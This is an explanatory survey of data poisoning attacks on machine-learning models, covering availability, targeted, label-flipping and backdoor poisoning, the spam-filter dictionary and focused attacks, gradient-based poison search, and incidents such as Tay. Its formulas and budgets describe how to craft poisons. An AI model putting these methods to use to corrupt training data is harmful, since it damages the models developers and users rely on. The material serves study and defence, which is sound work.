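# Availability, targeted and label-flipping data poisoning: how the attacker's goal changes the attack

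## What do "availability", "targeted" and "label-flipping" each describe?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker only has to plant bad examples (*poisons*) where somebody will collect them for training, and doesn't need to break into the model or the computer it runs on. The first known case, in 2006, misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and models of medical and financial records.

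"Availability" and "targeted" describe what the attacker wants to go wrong, while "label-flipping" describes what the attacker changes in the data. An attacker can flip labels in pursuit of either goal, so a label-flipping attack can also be an availability attack or a targeted one.

### Training and the attacker's budget

In supervised training, a developer collects examples and attaches a label to each, the answer that the model ought to give: a photograph with the word "dog", an email with the word "spam". The model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, with zero for a perfect answer and higher values for worse ones. Training is the search for the parameters that make the loss, summed over the training set $D$, as small as possible:

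$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)$$

Low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. As Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a lookup table that stores every training example with its label would score perfectly on the training set but be useless on anything else. The developer therefore keeps a test set out of training and measures test accuracy, the share of the test set that the model gets right. Papers on poisoning usually call this *clean accuracy*, to make clear that nobody has tampered with the test inputs. This method relies on what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data, and anyone who supplies part of the training data can make that assumption false.

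The damage depends on the attacker's *budget*, meaning the number or share of training examples the attacker may add or alter, and any limit on how far each may change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines this budget formally. The attacker may modify up to $n$ examples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. The attack is label flipping when $\epsilon = 0$, because only the labels can change, and *clean-label* when $\nu = 0$, because only the inputs can change. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label an honest annotator would give it. A looser version of the same model lets the attacker replace examples entirely.

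In practice, an attacker's budget depends on their access to the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues observe in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that where people carefully label the data by hand, it can be safe to assume that the attacker has no control over the labels. Malware detection is similar, because strangers submit the files but antivirus tools label them. Even a very small share of a dataset can be a lot of data. *SAGE* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired web domains to which the collection still pointed.

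### What goes wrong, and what the attacker changes

In an *availability attack*, which many papers call indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform worse on inputs in general. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer on one or a few chosen inputs, without modifying those inputs, and to behave normally elsewhere. A *subpopulation attack* falls between these two because it targets a whole group of similar inputs, such as one class or one kind of customer.

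An attacker can combine any goal with any means. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several combinations with a classifier that distinguishes dogs from parrots, and spam filters provide other examples.

| Goal | Label flipping | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Swap "dog" and "parrot" on many training photographs | Send spam that contains an entire dictionary, so that ordinary mail starts to look like spam |
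| Subpopulation | Add records that resemble one group of customers, with the wrong label on each | Send spam full of one company's name, so that all its mail lands in the junk folder |
| Targeted | Add copies of one chosen dog photograph labelled "parrot" | Alter a parrot photograph slightly, so that the network represents it like one chosen dog photograph |

A correctly labelled input can still look suspicious. An email with a dictionary pasted into it really is spam, but anyone who opened it would notice something odd. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "clean-label" more narrowly, for poisons whose inputs differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones. NIST's index lists clean-label poisoning under both availability violations and integrity violations, and it lists targeted attacks under integrity violations too. Most research on targeted attacks assumes that the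 attacker can't control the labels, because an attacker who can would easily hit a single target.

Some papers classify attacks separately by goal and method, but others combine the two. *SAGE* separates untargeted from targeted attacks and, independently, label-flipping from clean-label ones. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of training spread across many participants' machines, lists random label flipping as an untargeted attack and has a separate entry for targeted label flipping. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), however, uses label flipping to represent indiscriminate poisoning and backdoor triggers, hidden marks that set off the misbehaviour, to represent targeted poisoning. Because these two attacks differ in both goal and method, the experiment cannot show which difference is responsible if one is harder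 to notice.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The distinction is easiest to see in the mathematics. Write $P$ for the poisons and $B$ for the collection of all poison sets that the budget allows. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P \in B} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\,\cup\,P} \ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)$$

The part on the right is the victim's ordinary training run on clean data plus poisons. On the left, the attacker chooses the poisons according to how well the resulting model serves the objective $A$. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, and Cinà and colleagues use it as a common framework for indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

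The means of attack determine $B$. If only labels may change, $B$ contains clean inputs with new labels and nothing else. The goal determines $A$:

- For an availability attack, $A$ is the mean loss on ordinary inputs $V$ with their true labels: $\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.
- For a targeted attack on the input $x_t$, with $y_{adv}$ as the wrong answer the attacker wants, $A$ is $-\ell(f_\theta(x_t),y_{adv})$.
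- For a subpopulation attack on a group $G$, $A$ is the same quantity averaged over the group: $-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\ell(f_\theta(x),y_{adv})$.

The minus signs appear because the attacker wants a low loss under the wrong label, which means that the model gives the wrong answer with confidence. An attacker who does not care which wrong answer the model gives can instead maximise the loss under the true label, so that the model classifies a stop sign as anything except a stop sign.

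The targeted objective as written allows a solution that ruins the whole model along with the target, which the victim would soon notice. The version that Cinà and colleagues take from Muñoz-González and colleagues adds a second term to prevent this, so the attacker also tries to keep the loss low on ordinary validation data.

Training lowers the loss on data from the same distribution on which an availability attacker wants to raise it. A targeted attacker's goal conflicts with training only around one point, and training can fit everything else as usual.

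An availability attacker needs only a sample of ordinary inputs to stand in for $V$, whereas a targeted attacker has to know the target, or something very close to it, before training begins. Cinà and colleagues warn against expecting an attack built for particular test inputs to work on others, even others of the same class. An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a *surrogate model*, design poisons against it, and hope that they transfer to the victim's model.

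### One spam filter, two goals

The two-level problem usually takes a lot of computation to solve, because the attacker has to work out how each change to the poisons would alter the trained model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied a learner simple enough that the solution is almost obvious. The victim is an organisation that uses SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, and periodically retrains it on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers. The victim always correctly labels the attacker's emails as spam.

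SpamBayes gives every word $w$ a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail, or "ham") and 1 (a sign of spam):

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of ham messages that do. The filter smooths these scores slightly, then combines up to 150 of a message's most informative words into a message score, ignoring any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, a message score up to 0.15 means ham and a score above 0.9 means spam. The filter labels anything in between "unsure", which can be nearly as bad for the recipient as "spam" because some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder.

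To illustrate the weakness with invented numbers, suppose a training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a certain word occurs in 20 of the ham and 2 of the spam. Its score before smoothing is 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If SpamBayes then trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 100 ham and 10 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.52. The filter ignores scores that close to the middle, so the word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

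Nelson and colleagues make two observations about this learner. Adding one word to the attack does not change the score of a different word, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Extra words therefore never hurt the attacker. The best attack email $a$ maximises the expected spam score $I_a$ of the next legitimate message $m$, given the attacker's beliefs $p$ about what that message will contain:

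$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\,[\,I_a(m)\,]$$

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to send spam containing every possible word. This is the *dictionary attack*, which Nelson and colleagues tried with the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary (Aspell) and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the victim switches it off and sees the spammer's advertisements. An attacker who knows which email to stop needs to include only the words in that email, and this is the *focused attack*. In Nelson and colleagues' hypothetical example, a contractor sends spam containing the names of rival firms, their products and their employees, so that the rivals' bids never reach the client.

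Barreno and colleagues later compared dictionary and focused attacks that each used roughly ten attack emails, or 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The percentages below show the effect of the dictionary attacks on legitimate mail in general and of the focused attacks on the one message they targeted.

| Attack | Delivered as ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
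| Dictionary, Aspell words | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Dictionary, every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 10% of the target's words guessed | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, all guessed | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

With ten emails, an attacker who guesses half the words of one message stops it from arriving normally about 94% of the time. Ten emails filled with Usenet vocabulary do the same to about half of all legitimate mail. The targeted attack therefore seems to need fewer emails for the same success rate, but it depends on how much of the message the attacker can guess. If the attacker guesses only 10% of the words, most targeted messages still get through.

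The original experiments used larger inboxes and point the same way. The Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. A focused attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of targets, though with 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. (The paper gives those 300 as 16% of the original training mail. The arithmetic makes it 6%.)

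The dictionary attack also looks much smaller when measured in messages than in words. Nelson and colleagues found that when the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages in a 10,000-message inbox, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

### How the terms shifted

Nelson and colleagues call the focused attack a "Causative Targeted Availability attack". The name made sense in the scheme its terms come from, but it sounds like a contradiction to readers used to the current vocabulary.

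Barreno and colleagues proposed that scheme in 2006, with three independent axes. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe a finished model. *Specificity* runs from targeted to indiscriminate, which the paper describes as a continuous spectrum. *Security violation* separates integrity from availability, two standard terms in computer security. An integrity violation lets something harmful through. In 2006, an availability violation meant so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system became unusable. A poisoned classifier still returns answers, but it is unavailable in the sense that nobody can rely on it.

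The 2008 spam paper narrowed the term "availability violation" to false positives, legitimate mail that the filter throws away. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote of denial of service, "usually via false positives". Under either definition, blocking one competitor's bid is an availability violation with a narrow target.

Later authors replaced "causative" with "poisoning". *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used the newer word in 2012, including for the 2006 work. Cinà and colleagues still list violation and specificity as separate properties, and add a third, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. But when they sort actual attacks, they group indiscriminate poisoning with availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning with integrity. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which credits their framework, uses the same grouping. In it, availability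 poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor attacks violate integrity on a small set. NIST covers subpopulation attacks in its section on targeted poisoning.

Two of the original axes have in effect become one. The focused attack, classed as an availability attack in 2010, would be a targeted, integrity-violating attack under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions. The newer usage is simpler and fits image classifiers better, since they have no "harmful" class and a false positive has no special meaning. However, papers from before about 2012 may use "availability" in the older sense, so the term needs checking there.

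A second, more recent ambiguity is that some papers reserve "availability attack" for slight changes spread over a whole training set. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, uses the term but considers only imperceptible, clean-label poisoning. The goal is still high loss on ordinary inputs, but the limits on the attacker are very different from those in the dictionary attack, where the attacker adds 1% of the messages and can write anything in them.

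### Backdoors

A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that carries a *trigger*, a pattern that the attacker adds at test time. In the classic example, the attacker puts a small sticker on some training photographs and changes their labels to "parrot". The trained model classifies ordinary photographs correctly but classifies anything with the sticker as a parrot. In the notation above, $A$ is the negative of the mean loss on inputs with the trigger added, under the attacker's label. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a specialised form of targeted poisoning, whereas NIST puts them in a separate category. In practice, a backdoor attacker must alter data both during training and when the model is in use, while a targeted attacker can leave the chosen input unchanged.

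### Three incidents outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list three documented cases. One is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. It picked up offensive statements from users, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay comes closest of the three to an availability attack, because the damage was general and ended the service. It is less clear whether the users responsible intended that.

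The other two had narrower goals. At about the same time as the Tay episode, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to pass their later malicious messages. They did not need it to fail on other people's mail. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, somebody submitted samples similar but not identical to one family of ransomware, to spoil the classification of that family. Both are best described as subpopulation attacks. In Barreno and colleagues' older terms, the Gmail campaign was an integrity attack, because its purpose was to let harmful mail in.

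Cinà and colleagues mention a plain case of label flipping, unlike the other three. Extremists uploaded genuine photographs of portable ovens on wheels with the false tag "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search.

Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal's classifier all kept learning from new data after release. Their operators collected training data from the attackers, so the attackers did not need to break into the training set.

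## How does an attacker make a model worse on every input?

In the dictionary attack, the attacker could choose the best poison without calculating anything, because SpamBayes scores each word separately. In most models, a new training example shifts the whole model slightly, and its effect on other inputs depends on the rest of the training set, so the attacker has to search for the most harmful examples. Researchers have been developing attacks that do this since 2012. These attacks usually assume that the attacker can add a limited number of examples with any content, and knows both the training data and the learning algorithm.

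### Moving one example uphill

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published the first such attack on support vector machines (SVMs) in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two classes with a straight boundary and predicts the class from the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Its hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$ with labels $y = \pm 1$, is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it, so only examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side influence where it goes.

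The attack works as follows:

1. Collect a validation set of ordinary examples, to measure the damage.
2. Copy an example of one class and give it the label of the other, such as a handwritten 7 labelled "1".
3. Retrain the SVM with this poison in the training set.
4. Calculate how the validation loss would change if each pixel of the poison became slightly lighter or darker. Together these numbers form the gradient.
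5. Change the image by a small step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and leave the label alone.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising.

Step 4 is the hard one. Write $x_p$ for the content of the poison, $L_V$ for the loss on the validation set and $L_{tr}$ for the loss on the training set, poison included. The poison isn't in the validation set, so it affects $L_V$ only by changing the trained parameters $\theta^*$. If the attacker moved the poison but kept the old parameters, the validation loss would not change at all, and the gradient would be zero. The calculation therefore has to pass through the retrained model:

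$$\nabla_{x_p} L_V = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_V$$

The attacker could estimate the first factor by retraining once for every pixel, but there is a faster way. Training ends at a minimum, where the slope of the training loss is zero: $\nabla_\theta L_{tr} = 0$. After the poison moves and the model retrains, the slope must be zero again, so the parameters have to shift by exactly the amount that restores it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the result in a general form:

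$$\nabla_{x_p} L_V = -\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{tr})\,(\nabla^2_\theta L_{tr})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_V$$

From left to right, the factors are how the poison's pull on the parameters changes as the poison moves, how far the parameters shift in response to a pull, and how that shift affects the validation loss.

Suppose the model is a single number, fitted with squared loss to 99 clean numbers and one poison number. The best fit is the mean of all 100, so moving the poison by 100 moves the model by 1. The clean data limit the effect of each move, but the attacker can always move the poison further. A linear SVM has a similar weakness, because the validation loss can keep growing as the poison moves away from the real data. Biggio and colleagues therefore stopped the search when the poison was too far from the real data.

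They tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the same mislabelled image did before the search altered it. The search also visibly changed the images. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 straightened, making it look more like a 1.

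These were example runs on a tiny training set, and results varied widely between repetitions. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, but they defend the assumption as a worst case. The attacker also needs to control the label, which a spammer, for example, cannot do.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta L_{tr}$ has a row and a column for every parameter. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to attack a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier, with more than 450,000 parameters, so the matrix would have about 200 billion entries. An attacker can avoid writing out the matrix, but the formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and developers usually stop training a neural network before that.

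*Back-gradient optimisation* avoids the assumption by treating the trained model as the result of $T$ small updates, each with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{tr}(\theta_t, x_p)$$

The poison affects every update, and the attacker can add up its effects by applying the chain rule backwards from the last update to the first. Storing the parameters after every update would take too much memory, so the algorithm recalculates them by running training in reverse. It also cuts training short, to between 60 and 200 updates in the experiments where Muñoz-González and colleagues report the number.

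The first attacks used up to 20 poisoned examples against a spam filter and a ransomware detector, each trained on 100 examples. On the spam data, the error rate reached about 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

Ten poisons among 1,000 images of three digits caused no significant increase in the CNN's error, while the same attack raised the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons designed for logistic regression had no effect on the CNN, and poisons designed for the CNN did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips.

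Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) repeated the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST dataset in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. With poisons equal to 3% of the training set, the attack took 2,153 hours to compute, or about three months, and lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. The size of the dataset partly explains this small effect. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the share of poison at 3%, both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 SVM attack became weaker. Results from 100 or 1,000 images therefore overstate what the same share of poison would do to a larger dataset.

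Their own attack, *total gradient descent ascent* (TGDA), uses the formula with the matrix again but calculates only the product the attacker needs. It alternates between improving the poisons and training the victim's model on them, with 20 training steps per improvement by default. It also uses a second neural network to turn ordinary training images into poisons, instead of searching over individual images. The attacker can therefore produce thousands of poisons at once, and a larger budget doesn't lengthen the search.

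TGDA ran for 75 hours against the same CNN and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper network, by 5.54 points. The poisoned examples keep their original labels, and those made for neural networks look much like the images they came from.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that makes the combined training set as hard to fit as possible, but the CNN's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. Examples that are hard to learn don't necessarily make a model worse on other inputs, so the attacker has to measure the damage on ordinary data.

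An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model may still succeed. TGDA poisons made for the CNN lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poisons made for logistic regression itself. But poisons made for logistic regression lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

### Choosing the bad model first

All these searches are slow because changing the poisons changes the model. A *model-targeted* attack splits the search into two steps. The attacker first chooses parameters that perform badly, for example by training a model on heavily mislabelled data, and then looks for poisons that would lead the victim's training to those parameters.

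Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, do this one poison at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poisons so far, then finds the example on which this model does worst relative to the bad model:

$$(x_p, y_p) = \arg\max_{x,y}\;\big[\,\ell(\theta_{now};x,y) - \ell(\theta_{bad};x,y)\,\big]$$

Adding that example to the training set moves the current model towards the bad one. Suya and colleagues prove that the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds poisons. The proof covers models with convex losses, such as SVMs and logistic regression, but not neural networks. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how many poisons to add. The same procedure works for other goals if the attacker chooses a different bad model.

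The method also gives a minimum number of poisons. Training selects the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the bad parameters must do at least as well as every alternative $\theta$ on the clean data and poisons combined. Leaving out the terms for regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, the number of poisons must be at least

$$\frac{L(\theta_{bad};D) - L(\theta;D)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_{bad};x,y)\,]}$$

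where $L$ is the total loss on the clean training set $D$. The numerator is how far the bad model trails on clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poison can do to close the gap. If the gap were 500 and each poison could close at most 2 of it, the attacker would need at least 250.

Suya and colleagues tested availability attacks on SVMs with two datasets. On 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, adding 1,737 poisons (13% of the dataset's size) lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 94.6%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 874. The attack did more damage with proportionally fewer poisons on the second dataset, Dogfish, which contained 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish that a pretrained network had converted into lists of 2,048 numbers. Adding 169 poisons (9%) lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 71.7%.

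The formula suggests a partial answer to the question in the title of *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). If two classes form tight, widely separated groups, a boundary that misclassifies many examples must leave them far on the wrong side, which produces a high training loss and makes the numerator large. If many examples lie near the boundary, a small shift misclassifies them with little increase in training loss. A wider range of permitted inputs also helps the attacker, because a poison with extreme values can close more of the gap. A linear classifier is therefore most vulnerable when its classes are spread out and close together, and when the developer accepts extreme inputs. The digits and photographs differ in too many ways to show which property matters more.

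Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, took the idea to neural networks. They found bad parameters by changing a trained network's weights directly, in the direction that raised its loss. They then looked for poisons that would make training settle there. Training can settle only where the gradients from the whole dataset cancel out:

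$$g_{clean}(\theta_{bad}) + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}(\theta_{bad}) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient over each set of examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The attack, *gradient canceling*, adjusts the poisons until the sum is as close to zero as possible. The bad parameters stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model while adjusting the poisons. But for a neural network, cancellation doesn't guarantee success, because training from a new starting point may settle on different parameters.

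With a small budget, the attacker sometimes can't reach the chosen parameters. In logistic regression, a poisoned point supports the bad parameters when its label matches what they predict, and that support has a fixed maximum, however extreme the point is. Below a certain share of poisoned points, their gradients can't cancel those of the clean data. The mean in the earlier example has no such threshold, because a single number's pull under squared loss can grow without limit.

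### Why deep networks usually lose little

The attacks used different datasets and budgets, so only some of their results are directly comparable. Budgets below are relative to the number of clean training examples.

| Attack | Model and data | Budget | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM gradient ascent (2012) | SVM, two digits, 100 images | 1% | Error rose from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| Back-gradient (2017) | Logistic regression, three digits, 1,000 images | 1% | 2.3 points |
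| Back-gradient (2017) | CNN, three digits, 1,000 images | 1% | No significant loss |
| Model-targeted (2020) | SVM, digits 1 and 7 | 13% | 4.3 points |
| Model-targeted (2020) | SVM, dogs and fish | 9% | 26.8 points |
| TGDA (2022) | Logistic regression, MNIST | 3% | 2.8 points |
| TGDA (2022) | CNN, MNIST | 3% | 1.1 points |
| TGDA (2022) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 5.5 points |
| Gradient canceling (2023) | Logistic regression, MNIST | 3% | About 23 points |
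| Gradient canceling (2023) | CNN, MNIST | 3% | 9.6 points |
| Gradient canceling (2023) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 13.7 points |
| Gradient canceling (2023) | ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 3% | 13.2 points |

Deep networks seemed more resistant than they are partly because the attacks used against them were weak. With the same poisoning budget, gradient canceling reduced the MNIST CNN's accuracy by 9.6 points, more than eight times as much as TGDA did. Part of that advantage came from poisons with values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to that range, the drop in accuracy shrank to 5.9 points, still about five times TGDA's. The clipped figure better indicates what an attacker could do with ordinary image files.

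The CNN's remaining resistance seems real. On MNIST, it lost less than half as much accuracy as logistic regression under both TGDA and gradient canceling. A likely reason is that a deep network has enough parameters to fit many odd examples separately and leave its other answers almost unchanged. Logistic regression uses the same few weights for every input, so adjusting them to fit a poisoned image also affects its answers on ordinary ones. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many label-flipped images as there were clean ones, the CNN lost only 0.07 points of accuracy.

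Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns. Gradient canceling lowered the CNN's accuracy by 9.6 points with a 3% budget, 20.1 with 10%, and 23.8 when there were as many poisoned images as clean ones. Writing the bad parameters directly into the network lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. Reproducing those parameters exactly through poisoning would take nearly one poisoned image for every clean one, according to the estimate that Lu and colleagues found most useful in practice.

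Poisoning even 3% of a dataset as large as LAION-400M would take 12 million images, 300 times as many as an attacker could have controlled through expired domains. The largest training set in the table, TinyImageNet, has 100,000 images, so these experiments can't show how much damage a realistic share of poison would do in a dataset that large.

### Attacks on the neurons themselves

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reported an attack that caused losses of about 8–10 points in most tests with a much smaller budget. The attack exploits a known weakness of neural networks called the dying ReLU. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), artificial neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. A ReLU that outputs zero for every training example receives no gradient and may never recover.

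The attacker first pushes a private copy of the network into a state that should make neurons more likely to die. One version of the attack does this by choosing the order of 75 training examples, and the other by rearranging the network's weights. The attacker then uses *gradient inversion*, a technique that other researchers developed to reconstruct private training images from their gradients, to create synthetic images. The gradients of these images point in the same direction as those of a chosen digit in the damaged network. The attacker adds the images to the victim's training set, and the victim shuffles the data and trains a new network from its own starting point.

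Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a budget of 0.33%. After five passes through the data, most of the poisoned networks were about 86–88% accurate, compared with 96% for a clean one.

The choice of digit made a large difference. In the version based on ordering, poisons labelled "9" had almost no effect. Spreading 2,000 poisons over all ten digits did less lasting damage than using 200 with one label, and the network had nearly recovered by the third pass.

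The setting is very modest, with one small, fully connected network, one run per condition, and an attacker who knows the model and all its training data. Five passes may also be too few to distinguish permanent damage from slower learning. Li and colleagues compared the poisoned networks only with clean ones, so it is unclear whether 200 other strange images would have done as much harm. They also report overall accuracy but not how many neurons died or which digits the network got wrong. A network that failed on one of the ten digits would lose about ten points of accuracy, so some of these attacks may have damaged one class instead of the whole model.

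*Sponge poisoning* has almost the opposite effect on neurons, and makes a model slow instead of wrong. Some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and ReLU networks normally produce many zeros. Sponge poisoning makes as many neurons as possible give non-zero outputs, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications. The model's answers can stay just as accurate, so a developer would notice the attack only by measuring how much time or energy each prediction takes.

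## What can an attacker do by changing labels alone?

The most damaging attacks so far depended on inputs the attacker had written. Many people who can't write inputs can still control some of the labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million photographs in ImageNet (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023, *Label Poisoning is All You Need*). Anyone can sign up for such work. Because honest workers also make mistakes, a few colluding workers can mislabel images without standing out.

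Suppose an attacker can change 50 labels in a collection of animal photographs. For an availability attack, they could change 50 labels at random or search for the 50 changes that hurt the model most. They could instead relabel 50 dogs as parrots to attack a subpopulation, or relabel the 50 photographs that look most like one particular dog to attack a single target.

### Random flips and chosen flips

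Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published a preliminary study of label flips, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), a year before their gradient attack on support vector machines (SVMs). They showed that an attacker who controls training data could subvert an SVM. Their attack used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. They also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples from which an SVM learns.

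*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. Flips can't be judged one at a time, because each changes the classifier and therefore the effect of the others. There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues gave up trying to check them all after a month on a 12-core workstation.

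Their shortcut compares two classifiers. Write $D_{flip}$ for the training set after the flips, $\theta_{clean}$ for the SVM trained on the original labels and $\theta_{flip}$ for the SVM trained on the flipped ones. Leaving out regularisation, the attacker looks for the flips that minimise

$$L(\theta_{flip};D_{flip}) - L(\theta_{clean};D_{flip})$$

The first term is small when the victim's new SVM fits the flipped labels well. The second is large when the original SVM strongly disagrees with those labels. Flips that meet both conditions have moved the boundary a long way. The algorithm gives each example one weight for its true label and another for the opposite label. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted examples and shifting weight towards the most useful flips, within the budget. It usually converges after 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300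 examples.

Xiao and colleagues compared this attack with three simpler ones on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of 100 labels each time. Random flips hardly changed the error rate. Flipping the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might, did the least damage, and flipping those furthest from it, as a spiteful labeller might, did more. The optimised flips did the most damage. For an SVM with a curved boundary (a radial basis function, or RBF, kernel), they raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another.

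They then used ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each. On many of them, 20 optimised flips raised the curved SVM's error rate to 50%, no better than random guessing. When many flips were allowed, the furthest-first attack sometimes pushed the error rate above 50%. That is worse for the attacker than 50%, because a two-class model that is usually wrong becomes useful again when its answers are reversed.

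The 10% budget may not carry over to larger datasets. Xiao and colleagues found that as the training set grew, the share of labels an attacker had to flip to reach 50% error stayed roughly constant for linear SVMs but increased for SVMs with curved boundaries. In a small dataset the examples lie far apart, so one wrong label can bend a curved boundary a lot.

### Why random mistakes do so little

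Random label errors largely cancel out because they are spread across many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled MNIST digit, and the network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly.

This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one, even though 89% of the labels are wrong. If the random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, about 10 of every 100 are right by chance. With the clean example, there are about 11 correct labels, compared with about 10 for each of the nine wrong digits.

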